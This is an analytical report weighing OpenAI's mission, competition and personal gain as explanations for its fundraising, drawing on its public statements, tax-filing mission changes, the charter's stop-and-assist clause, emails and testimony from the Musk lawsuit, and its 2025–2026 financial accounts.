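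In the letter, OpenAI also said that without more capital in 2019 it would have been "overtaken by far better funded for-profit enterprises". In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI had explained that it needed more capital because AI requires so much computing power. It didn't mention anyone else's funding, and it brought up a race only to say that it would merge with another organisation to avoid one. Both explanations can be true, because OpenAI's 2018 charter had already tied its mission to being at the cutting edge of AI. Private emails from the period are a better guide to which reason mattered more.

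At least one of the letter's figures, the cost of GPT-3, looks too high. OpenAI wrote that this 2020 language model took more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, from 2018, and that the cost of developing it ran "into the billions of dollars". But the donations, credits and investments that OpenAI lists for the years up to 2019 total only about $1.3 billion, which also had to pay for everything else the lab did. The claim might hold if it includes computers that Microsoft paid for separately. Otherwise it overstates the cost, as one would expect from advocates trying to show that donations could never have covered it.

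The letter differs even more from the December post, in which OpenAI treated competition as a sign that its mission was spreading. In the letter, OpenAI called the growth of its rivals a threat to that mission, because AGI might end up in the hands of a few powerful people and companies. OpenAI again described competition favorably in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, writing that it drives progress, gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power.

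OpenAI could reconcile all this by saying that competition is good as long as OpenAI is one of the competitors. That position is coherent and may be right, but nearly any company would say the same about its own market.

### "Commercial scale" and "mission scale"

OpenAI's two funding announcements of 2026 mention users before the mission. In February, OpenAI began by saying that demand for AI was surging among consumers, developers and businesses, and that meeting it would take compute, distribution and capital. It then predicted that leadership would go to whoever could build infrastructure fast enough to meet the demand and turn that infrastructure into products people rely on. OpenAI mentioned its mission at the end of that paragraph, as something the money would help it pursue faster.

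In March, when the round closed at $122 billion, OpenAI titled one section of its announcement "Compute is a strategic advantage". Compute gives OpenAI an advantage only if it has more than its competitors. If every lab had as much compute as it could use, OpenAI would be just as able to build AGI, but it would lose that advantage. The mission can therefore explain why OpenAI needs compute, but only competition explains why it would need more than other labs.

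A heading in an announcement aimed at investors is weak evidence of a company's motives. Investors want to know why a company will beat its rivals, and even a lab that cared only about its mission would have to tell them something similar to get their money. The description of how the business grows is more revealing. OpenAI called it a flywheel: more compute leads to more intelligent models, which lead to better products, which bring in more users and revenue, which pay for more compute. This loop has no end point, so it can always use more money, whereas a lab saving up for a particular machine would eventually have enough. The announcement of OpenAI's largest funding round also doesn't mention AGI.

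The mission appears in a single sentence: "This is commercial scale, and it is mission scale." OpenAI equated the two by arguing that the fastest way to spread the benefits of AI is to give people useful AI early. On this view, ChatGPT's growth to 900 million weekly users by then was a large success for the mission.

This argument has some merit, since most of those users paid nothing and OpenAI needs a great many chips to serve them. But people who use Google's or Anthropic's chatbot benefit from AI as well. If the mission is to spread the benefits, its success depends on how many people use good AI from any company. OpenAI said in the same announcement that ChatGPT had six times as many monthly web visits as the next largest AI app. That lead is worth a lot to shareholders, but it serves the mission only if people are better off with ChatGPT than with the alternatives, which OpenAI did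 not try to show.

Less than four weeks later, Altman gave the general public a different reason for buying the same chips. He conceded that it looks weird to buy "huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small", and said that a belief in "universal prosperity" drives the purchases. He wrote that OpenAI has to build a lot of infrastructure and make it much cheaper so that everyone can have AI systems with plenty of compute behind them. He did not mention an advantage over other labs. He had given broader reasons in 2025, when he appeared with Nvidia's chief executive to announce a data-centre deal. In remarks published by Nvidia, he called infrastructure the fuel to "drive better models, drive revenue, drive everything".

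OpenAI's stated reason for needing money changed from strategic advantage on 31 March to universal prosperity on 26 April. The most likely explanation is that it was addressing a different audience, since its needs can't have changed much in that time.

### How the mission changed in the tax filings

American charities have to describe their mission each year on Form 990, a public tax return. The Internal Revenue Service can use the wording to judge whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) compared the text of every OpenAI return from 2016 to 2024.

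| Tax year | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|
| 2016 | First version: to advance digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and to help the world build safe AI |
| 2018 | Removed a passage about working as part of a larger community and sharing plans openly |
| 2020 | Cut "as a whole" from "humanity as a whole" |
| 2021 | Replaced helping the world to build safe AI with developing and deploying it itself |
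| 2022 | Added "safely", so that its AI "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Replaced the whole text with one sentence: to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity |

The last change attracted the most attention because it removed the word "safely". Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies how nonprofits answer to the public, noticed it first. In *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?*, he takes it as an explicit signal that OpenAI now puts profits above the safety of its products. He adds that it will be hard to hold the company's two boards to a commitment to safety, because neither board's mission contains one.

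Willison's comparison shows "safely" only in the filings for 2022 and 2023. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, overstated the change by writing that the word had been in every previous filing. The filings before 2022 did mention "safe AI technology", but the 2024 version includes neither wording.

Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal—benefiting humanity". OpenAI wrote this in its December 2024 post, almost eleven months before it completed the tax return, to explain a rewording it dated to 2019. The statement therefore doesn't explain why the return changed when it did, but it does suggest a possible innocent reason. The charter already used the one-sentence mission in 2018, so OpenAI may simply have updated the form to match what it had been saying elsewhere for years.

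The form gives some support to that reading. Altman signed OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* on 17 November 2025, three weeks after the company finished its reorganisation. Further down the form, OpenAI still described the importance of building AI that "safely benefits humanity" in its account of the year's work. If OpenAI had wanted to remove the idea entirely, it would probably have removed it there too.

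The founding announcement now on OpenAI's website also lacks the word "safely". The original said OpenAI wanted AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", while the current version reads "as possible". Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) reproduced the original on the day of the announcement, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same wording.

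The 2024 tax filing also dropped the claim that OpenAI is unconstrained by a need for financial return, which matters more to the question of money than the loss of "safely". The filings for 2019 to 2023 had kept that claim, although OpenAI already had investors who expected to be paid. OpenAI could have defended the wording on the grounds that the nonprofit itself owed them nothing, but as a description of the whole organisation it had been wrong for years. Removing it made the filing more accurate, but also took out the only words in the filing's mission statement that separated the mission from the pursuit of returns. The sentence that remains is compatible with any level of returns, though the founding announcement on OpenAI's website still includes the deleted words.

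### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI has described one situation in which it would need less money. Its 2018 charter expressed concern that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for precautions. In the charter's stop-and-assist clause, OpenAI therefore promised that if a project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but it said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

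The clause is valuable as evidence because a company that wanted to lead regardless of its purpose would never promise to help a rival that was about to win. OpenAI repeated the idea to investors in 2019, saying it was willing to merge with such an organisation even if the investors received nothing.

The charter's clause on rivals is also open to interpretation. It doesn't specify who decides whether a rival shares OpenAI's values or who estimates the rival's chances of success, so a lab could keep the clause indefinitely without ever finding a rival that qualified.

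The 2026 principles don't include the commitment to step aside for a safer project, and Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles*, concluded that the company would no longer do so. In *Our principles*, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Cooperating temporarily would be a much smaller sacrifice than ceasing to compete.

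That goes too far, because the principles didn't replace the charter. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, with the clause intact, and OpenAI has a legal reason to keep it there. When California agreed not to oppose the reorganisation, OpenAI accepted conditions in the state Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), including that the new company will publish the OpenAI Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission".

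It is less clear how much this protects the clause. A strict reader could say that OpenAI has told the state it will use these principles, and that the attorney general dropped his objections partly because of that. On a looser reading, OpenAI only has to keep a document on a web page. The agreement doesn't expressly forbid OpenAI to edit the document. OpenAI does have to give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it changes the company's mission in the "Delaware charter", the legal certificate that set up the company. But that is a separate document from the OpenAI Charter, and the notice requirement doesn't cover the principles in the OpenAI Charter.

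The clause therefore remains in place, but with weaker backing than in 2019. Investors and employees then signed agreements that put the charter ahead of their own money, whereas the agreement with California requires OpenAI to publish the charter. In its public policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI (2026) also said that the five new principles guide its work. The company could let the clause lapse without announcing it by continuing to cite the newer list. Evidence of OpenAI's conduct, rather than its published promise, is needed to show whether it has ever acted on the clause.

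### Why the mission can't explain the amount

OpenAI risks nothing by calling a data centre a step towards universal prosperity, because nobody could prove the description false. Even the tax return, which Altman signed under penalty of perjury, is not much stronger evidence, since a court could hardly find that a statement of an organisation's purpose was a lie. Statements that could have harmed OpenAI, such as its warnings to investors and its promise to help a rival, deserve more weight. Both date from 2018 and 2019, when OpenAI was raising far less money.

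OpenAI's statements in the table shift from mission toward competition, but some of this apparent shift is due to a change of audience. Rivals' budgets are absent from the first three statements and prominent in the next two, and by 2026 OpenAI was talking about leadership and advantage. Over the same period, it went from addressing researchers to addressing regulators and the world's largest investors. The principles of April 2026, which it wrote for the public, were still purely a statement of mission.

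A more basic problem with using the mission to explain the sums is that the mission has hardly changed, while the sums have grown more than a hundredfold. OpenAI has stated its mission in nearly the same sentence since 2018. That mission was compatible with raising $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019 and $122 billion in 2026, and it would presumably be compatible with raising $1 trillion. It may explain why OpenAI wants money at all, but an explanation of the growth has to include something that changed.

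OpenAI's best reply is that it learned the technology would cost more than it had thought. By its own account, it underestimated the compute it would need in 2015, and again in 2019, when it put the cost of AGI at about $10 billion. An organisation can keep the same purpose and find that achieving it costs far more than expected. STVP's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2024), a talk at Stanford, states bluntly that large neural networks "need the compute, end of story".

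This reply is convincing for the early years. The jump in computing power from GPT-1 to GPT-3 came from OpenAI's own research, before ChatGPT set off the present spending race. When OpenAI announced its first large increase in 2019, it also gave the technical reason.

This explanation is less convincing from 2024 on. The reasoning models gave OpenAI a real reason to want more compute, but in its later statements in the table, OpenAI never replaces the $10 billion with a new estimate of what AGI will cost. It cites other companies' budgets, user numbers and a flywheel instead. OpenAI told its investors in March 2026 that the cost of a given amount of AI has been falling, so the total is rising because OpenAI wants to produce so much more of it. None of this proves that AGI is cheap, but if the technology alone had driven the estimate up from $10 billion, OpenAI could have said what it had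 learned and roughly how much that added to the cost.

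## What internal records and sworn testimony show

Some of what OpenAI's founders told one another about money between 2015 and 2018 is now public because one of them later sued the others. These records are a useful check on the company's public statements because the founders had no shareholders to reassure yet and were still arguing about whether to have a for-profit company.

Elon Musk first sued OpenAI in February 2024. Five days later, OpenAI (2024) published a few of his old emails to show that he had known the lab needed more money than donors would give. That December, it released many more emails, along with text messages, in a timeline of the dispute (OpenAI, 2024). Musk's lawyers then obtained the private journal of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. They quoted the journal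 in a court filing, and OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) responded with longer extracts. Other emails became public as court exhibits.

### The lawsuit and its outcome

Musk argued that Altman and Brockman had broken a promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit and enriched themselves by doing so. In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused OpenAI's request to decide the claims without a trial, Law360 reported. The trial began in Oakland, California, in late April and lasted three weeks. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

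The time limit for Musk's claims was three years, and the jury did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). No court has therefore decided whether OpenAI betrayed its mission. The verdict does not vindicate OpenAI or show that Musk would have won if he had sued earlier.

The American Bazaar reported that Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. Despite its headline, The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) says only that he will file an appeal. No appeals ruling had been publicly reported by early December 2026. The judge had suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because when the time limit ran out is a question of fact and the jury had plenty of evidence for its answer.

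### A rival from the start

The idea of beating a rival predates OpenAI. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the email from the court record.

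Rivals' budgets also influenced the first sum OpenAI announced. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them to announce $1 billion because a smaller number would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending. That comparison is in the full email, but OpenAI cut it from the quotation in the body of its post. The founding announcement did not mention anyone else's budget, so the public and private reasons already differed in 2015.

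The table sorts the main documents by the reason their writers gave. Ilya Sutskever, who appears in several of them, co-founded OpenAI and led its research.

| Date | Writer and purpose | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Altman proposes an AI lab | A rival's lead (Google) |
| June 2017 | Sutskever asks for ten times as many chips | The task's cost, and the minimum needed to compete |
| 12 July 2017 | Sutskever asks for large amounts of capital | The task's cost, and a hardware lead over rivals |
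| 21 July 2017 | Musk and Brockman discuss a for-profit | A rival (China) |
| 20 September 2017 | Brockman and Sutskever object to Musk's terms | Control |
| November 2017 | Brockman weighs the options in his journal | The task's cost, and control |
| 31 January 2018 | Musk calls for a major expansion | A rival's lead (Google) |
| 31 January 2018 | Brockman replies with a three-year plan | Mainly the task's cost |
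| February 2018 | Musk forwards a proposal to join Tesla | A rival's lead (Google) |
| December 2018 | Musk tells OpenAI to raise billions a year | A rival's lead (Google and DeepMind) |

In these emails, Musk cited a rival every time he pressed for more money. Sutskever and Brockman also gave technical reasons, and Sutskever's are detailed enough to examine.

### How the founders worked out what AGI would cost

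In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that powerful ideas come from top people and that massive clusters of computers "play a less important role". By June 2017 he had changed his mind, because researchers had learned to spread a single experiment over hundreds of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. Previously, a large cluster had let a lab run many experiments side by side, which Sutskever considered much less useful. Now a lab could run one experiment a hundred times as large in about the same time, and he attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly.

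OpenAI had seen this in its work on Dota 2, a competitive video game. Each experiment on the simple version, with one player on each side, used more than a thousand processor cores. The full game, with five on each side, would need experiments at least ten times as large.

Even a lab with no rivals would have wanted more chips after learning this. But Sutskever also wrote that, as a result, the smallest cluster a lab needed to be competitive was now 10 to 100 times as large as before.

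A month later, in an email headed "The business of building AGI", he used the finding to estimate that the hardware needed for AGI would cost less than $10 billion in total. He argued that AI breakthroughs had usually come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of longer experiments and build a bigger model if training takes less time. He concluded that the speed of the hardware limits what anyone can discover, just as physicists can't make up for a particle accelerator that is too small by being clever. OpenAI still lacked several key ideas for AGI, but he expected researchers to find them once they had enough hardware.

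The $10 billion estimate in OpenAI's later public account therefore goes back at least to July 2017, and Sutskever based it on his view of how AI research works, without mentioning market share. That's good evidence for the mission explanation in the early years. The estimate may also have turned out too low for an innocent reason. Sutskever expected deep learning hardware to become ten times faster every year for four or five years, a gain of at least 10,000-fold. Chips improved far more slowly, and a lab that had counted on such a gain would have had to buy many more of them.

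The same email contains a second argument, about Google. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's two AI labs, had about 100,000 GPUs and that Facebook's lab had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, at a cost of up to $18 million over the next year, which would still have left OpenAI with a twentieth as many as Google Brain. He also wanted to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". One way was to get exclusive access to chips from the startup Cerebras, which he thought would put OpenAI far ahead of the competition.

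Exclusive access to chips is hard to justify by the cost of building AGI, which requires chips but doesn't require other labs to go without them. But Sutskever probably didn't want exclusive access for commercial reasons. OpenAI had nothing to sell in 2017, and he and Brockman wrote that September that they shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's other AI lab, DeepMind, would create an "AGI dictatorship". They were competing to get to AGI before people they didn't trust with it. Their private reasoning combined mission and competition seven years before OpenAI used other companies' budgets to justify its own.

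### From the Dota win to the break with Musk

The founders were discussing a for-profit company by mid-July 2017. According to Brockman's notes of a meeting on 13 July, Musk said that a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be any longer. Brockman and Sutskever agreed "for a number of reasons", which the notes don't list. On 21 July Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and said it was perhaps "another reason to change course". Brockman replied that OpenAI should become a for-profit AI research and hardware company in 2018, and later a government project.

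On 11 August OpenAI's bot beat the world's best players at one-on-one Dota. Musk wrote that night that it was time for the next step and that "this is the triggering event". This supports the mission explanation if fundraising that follows technical findings is evidence for it. But the publicity from the win also made it a good time to ask for money. A month earlier, Sutskever had told Musk that OpenAI's need for funding would grow with the size of its results.

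When the talks turned to control, Musk wanted a majority of the shares and the job of chief executive. According to OpenAI, he said on one call that he didn't care about equity for himself but had to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. His wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for the new venture on 15 September.

Five days later Brockman and Sutskever wrote that they could not accept a structure in which Musk might end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk replied within minutes that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and operations in the meantime.

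This is among the best evidence for the mission in the record, because OpenAI gave something up. In the same email, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that joining forces with him would give the mission its greatest chance of success. A lab that wanted only to catch up with Google would have had a strong reason to take the deal. They may also have disliked the idea of working for him, though they offered to give up their equity and make themselves easy to fire.

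After the talks failed, Musk proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, where it would have had an immediate budget of $1 billion. OpenAI turned this down too. Brockman and Sutskever had already objected to buying Cerebras through Tesla, on the grounds that Tesla's duty to maximise shareholders' returns was "not aligned with OpenAI's mission", but OpenAI says it refused the merger because its team did not want to work at Tesla.

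### How much OpenAI needed, and how soon

Brockman's November 2017 journal makes the shortage look less urgent than OpenAI's later accounts do. He wrote that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". He worried about getting stuck in a structure that could never raise the billions OpenAI would need later. According to his notes of a meeting with Musk, Musk complained that he had ended up giving 70% of the cash and that donors who saw a figure of $10 billion would "run to the hills".

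Brockman's first choice that month was a for-profit with suitable controls, followed by a well-funded nonprofit, and then quitting to start something new. OpenAI tried fundraising as a nonprofit first. For a time, the founders planned to raise $10 billion by selling digital tokens to the public, which would have involved a for-profit subsidiary, but they had dropped the idea by the end of January 2018.

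On 31 January Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied that the people he had spoken to were willing to donate but had a "very large appetite" for investing. OpenAI was also losing recruits, almost always over pay. These are practical reasons to stop being a nonprofit, whether a lab wants the money to do good or to compete with its rivals.

Brockman also wrote that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit and that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". Later that year, OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with a careful rival. The founders were already saying much the same to each other in private, which is some evidence that the promise was sincere. But Brockman put both points under the heading "Moral high ground", as ways to keep what he called "our biggest tool". He could have believed both and still seen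 that a reputation for putting humanity first would help OpenAI recruit and raise money.

Musk left in February. Early that month he had forwarded an email suggesting that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow" and commented that Tesla was the only path that could "even hope to hold a candle to Google". On 17 December Altman told him that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth, and was planning to move its computing from Google to Microsoft. Nine days later Musk wrote, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it", which OpenAI has quoted ever since.

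OpenAI uses Musk's email to show how much money its mission required. The email begins by putting OpenAI's chance of "being relevant to DeepMind/Google" without a dramatic change at 0%. The billions Musk called for were what he thought OpenAI needed to become relevant, not an estimate of what AGI would cost. Musk also added the demand that the money come "immediately", since Altman had just told him the lab was funded for two years.

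OpenAI's March 2024 post says the founders realised they needed "billions of dollars per year" after working out in early 2017 how much compute AGI might take. The 2017 documents OpenAI has released give a total of under $10 billion for hardware, with spending rising each year. These figures could be consistent if most of the spending came in the final years. Still, the clearest statement of the annual figure is from Musk, who had left OpenAI by the time he made it and was talking about Google.

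### What the witnesses said

Altman, Brockman, Musk and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified at the trial. Altman explained the break with Musk mainly in terms of control. "We didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person," he told the jury, according to AP. He also said that Musk had abandoned OpenAI, broken his promises and "jeopardized the mission". This implies that the mission depended on money, but it doesn't show how much was needed or for what.

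OpenAI's lawyers argued more directly that OpenAI had to restructure to compete in an expensive race against Google DeepMind, The Decoder reported. The company's lawyers had told California's attorney general something similar a year earlier. Both times they were defending a charity's decision to act like a business, so they had good reason to present competition as a necessity.

Nadella testified that Musk had never told him Microsoft's investments broke any commitment, which helped the defence but has little bearing on why OpenAI wanted the money. Microsoft's own motive is clearer from a June 2019 email in which its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Nadella that Microsoft was several years behind its competitors in large-scale machine learning. Nadella forwarded the email to explain why he wanted to invest. Fear of Google therefore helped persuade Microsoft to provide the first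 $1 billion, even if OpenAI had asked for it purely to build AGI.

Sutskever's 2017 emails are better evidence of his reasons than anything he could say years later, because he wrote them before anyone had sued and was making the technical case to someone who could reject it.

### Personal gain as a third explanation

The founders may also have wanted a for-profit company because it could make them rich. Altman's 2015 proposal included "startup-like compensation" for staff if the project worked. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever admitted to Musk and Altman that they had let "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions. They had thought their equity was good enough, so they had not pushed back on Musk's demand for control.

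In one journal entry, Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. He revealed during the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. He responded to the charge of greed by saying that the mission was his main motive.

The reply is weak evidence on its own, because almost any defendant accused of enriching himself would say the same. The size of the stake doesn't prove much either, because a founder who cared only about the mission would also be rich if he had accepted ordinary equity in a company that did this well. The journal entry and the 2017 confession are stronger evidence, since Brockman wrote the first for himself and both men were embarrassed by the second. Together they show that the founders were thinking about money when they chose a structure, but not that OpenAI would have stayed a nonprofit without that motive, because raising $10 billion in donations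 really was difficult.

Personal gain explains the form of the investment better than its amount. It gives the founders a reason to prefer shares to donations, but not to raise $122 billion in particular, because each round reduces the fraction of the company that existing shareholders own. They gain from a round only if the money increases the company's value enough to outweigh this dilution, which usually means staying ahead of competitors. A founder who wants to be rich will therefore mostly want to raise the amount that the competitive explanation predicts.

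### How far to trust these records

The emails and the journal have a major advantage over OpenAI's later statements because the founders wrote them years before the lawsuit. But the two sides in the lawsuit chose most of what the public has seen, and both trimmed it.

Musk's lawyers wrote that he had insisted OpenAI remain an "essentially philanthropic endeavor". The notes of that call show him asking how to turn the nonprofit into something essentially philanthropic that was also a "B-corp or C-corp", both for-profit forms. OpenAI rightly objected to the selective quotation, but it had also quoted Musk selectively in its December 2024 timeline, which said he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". In the attached email, he goes on to say that "this will change quickly" and that he expected to end up with about a quarter of the influence on a board of sixteen.

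Much else remains hidden. OpenAI blacked out whole passages of the emails it released. In February 2026, according to Law360, it also opposed an attempt by authors and newspapers to obtain Brockman's journal for a separate copyright case, calling the demand a "severe invasion of privacy". That may be a fair complaint, but outsiders still have only extracts from the journal.

The lawyers' closing speeches were largely about whom to believe. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* quotes Musk's lawyer as saying that the defendants could not win unless the jury trusted Altman, while the defendants' lawyers replied that all the documents supported him. The jury did not have to resolve that dispute because it decided the case on the filing deadline.

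Most of these emails went to Musk, who was OpenAI's largest donor and had been worrying about DeepMind since at least early 2016, so anyone who wanted his money had a reason to mention Google. The comparisons of GPU numbers may therefore overstate how much Sutskever cared about the race. Brockman wasn't writing his journal for Musk, and the November extracts are mostly about whether OpenAI could raise enough money and who would control it. They mention rivals mainly because Musk might become one.

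Even a complete and honest record of 2017 would not explain how much OpenAI raised in 2026. Brockman's upper limit for 2018 was $150 million, and the March 2026 round was about 800 times that. The founders were budgeting for a research lab with no customers. Their documents explain well why OpenAI stopped relying on donations, but they don't cover the cost of running a chatbot for a billion people or of the data centres OpenAI has already ordered.

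## What the accounts show the money pays for

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in about $10 billion and had costs of about $23.5 billion, including stock-based pay. Investors have to cover much of the difference, so OpenAI's costs are better evidence of what it needs the money for today than its founders' old emails are.

OpenAI has not published audited accounts. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company has been preparing confidentially for a stock market listing, so outsiders depend on leaks. The 2025 figures come from audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained. The 2026 figures come from investor documents that newspapers saw, or from people who described the company's finances to reporters.

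### Losses and cash

OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was almost 50% higher than the second quarter's $6.7 billion, but its loss also grew. The adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, compared with $1.50 in the second quarter. The Financial Times reported a larger operating loss for the third quarter, about $13.5 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*.

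The losses of $10.9 billion and $13.5 billion appear to describe the same result. The smaller, adjusted figure leaves out $2.6 billion of staff pay in shares, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which cites the Journal. Paying staff in shares costs OpenAI no cash, so the adjusted loss is closer to what it has to raise.

OpenAI expects its cash burn, the cash it spends beyond what it takes in, to be $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). The 2026 figure is about 80% above an earlier forecast, so that forecast must have been around $25 billion. OpenAI also expects revenue to triple, from about $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027.

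A company's losses and cash burn can differ widely because it records a cost when it uses a service but spends the cash when it pays the bill. At the end of 2025, for example, OpenAI owed Microsoft $3.6 billion. A deposit on a data centre has the opposite effect, since the company pays at once and records the cost over the years of use. In 2025, these timing differences kept OpenAI's cash burn well below its operating loss. *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026) reports an operating loss of $20.9 billion and a cash burn of $8.5 billion.

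The net loss for 2025 is an even worse guide to what the money pays for. It was $60.4 billion before OpenAI assigned part of it to holders of minority stakes, but $41.6 billion of that was a non-cash charge. Investors held claims that could convert into shares, and when those claims rose in value, accounting rules required OpenAI to record the increase as a loss.

In 2026, cash burn has roughly caught up with the adjusted loss, at $45 billion for the year, or about $11 billion a quarter. OpenAI expects to burn $85 billion across 2026 and 2027. The $122 billion round from March would cover that if all the money arrived in time, but OpenAI went back to investors six months later. It may not expect all the committed money in time, or it may be raising money for bills due after 2027.

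### The $70 billion that became $50 billion

In September 2026, press reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue (usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) at about $70 billion. On 8 October, OpenAI told investors in documents that the figure for the end of September was just under $50 billion. Blake treats the gap as a difference in method between the company and the press. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, writes that OpenAI itself had given investors the higher figure a month earlier, which would be more serious. Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) that the $70 billion counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, while OpenAI normally counts only its own share of some of those sales.

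The quarterly results support the lower number. Annualised revenue of $50 billion means about $4.2 billion in September, which is plausible for a growing company that took in $10 billion over the quarter. Annualised revenue of $70 billion would mean $5.8 billion in September, leaving an average of $2.1 billion for July and August, less than in a typical month in the spring.

This dispute hardly affects how much money OpenAI needs. A company that counts a partner's sales in full should also count the cost of making them. Anthropic books the whole sale as revenue and the computing and the partner's cut as expenses, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Either method gives the same loss and cash burn. But the business looks 40% bigger with $70 billion in revenue than with $50 billion, and that could affect what investors will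 pay for a share of it.

### Where the money went in 2025

The latest year with a full breakdown is 2025. The table uses the accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026). Zitron is a well-known critic of the AI industry, but says the Financial Times independently verified the documents.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Share of 2025 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
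| Revenue | $3.7 billion | $13.1 billion | – |
| Research and development | $7.8 billion | $19.2 billion | 56% |
| Cost of revenue | $2.7 billion | $7.5 billion | 22% |
| Sales and marketing | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion | 17% |
| Administration | $0.9 billion | $1.6 billion | 5% |
| Operating loss | $8.8 billion | $20.9 billion | – |

Cost of revenue is what a company spends to deliver its product, which for OpenAI mostly means running its models.

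Without its spending on research and development, OpenAI would have lost only $1.7 billion in 2025. Its customers paid for nearly everything else, including whatever it spent on people who use ChatGPT for free. This is the best evidence in the accounts for the mission explanation, because a company that was only buying market share would lose most of its money on serving and recruiting customers. But the research also produces the next version of the product. If OpenAI had stopped improving its models while Google and Anthropic continued, many of its customers would probably have left, along with the revenue that covered its other costs.

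### Research and training

OpenAI's cloud computing bill rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's documentation. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025 to research and development, so the research share fell from about three quarters to a little over half. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) also puts the 2025 split between research and inference at roughly even.

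The leaked accounts suggest a somewhat higher share for research. Microsoft charged OpenAI $17.2 billion in 2025, and OpenAI booked $10.6 billion of that, or 62%, as research and development. Zitron thinks this was mostly spent on training models. Part of it could be for other services, so half to three fifths is a reasonable estimate of the share for 2025. There is no comparable split for 2026, when Epoch AI expects OpenAI's total compute spending to reach about $50 billion.

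OpenAI spent more because it wanted much more computing, not because computing prices rose. Epoch AI estimates that the company's computing capacity more than quadrupled during 2025, while its cloud bill for the year was 2.4 times the previous year's.

OpenAI used most of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and other research, and little for the final training runs that produce the models it releases. Epoch AI found a similar pattern in the documents that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai published when they listed their shares.

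A lab with no rivals would also have to run experiments, many of which would fail, but it could run them one after another over several years, on fewer chips. A lab in a race has to run them at the same time. The research compute OpenAI needs each year therefore depends on how fast it wants to reach AGI as well as on how hard AGI is to build, and rivals strongly influence that speed.

GPT-5 shows that competition can also reduce the compute that goes into a model. OpenAI used less compute in GPT-5's final training run than it had for GPT-4.5, an older model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably chose not to spend longer on training because of market pressure. A lab that cared only about making the best system it could might have waited.

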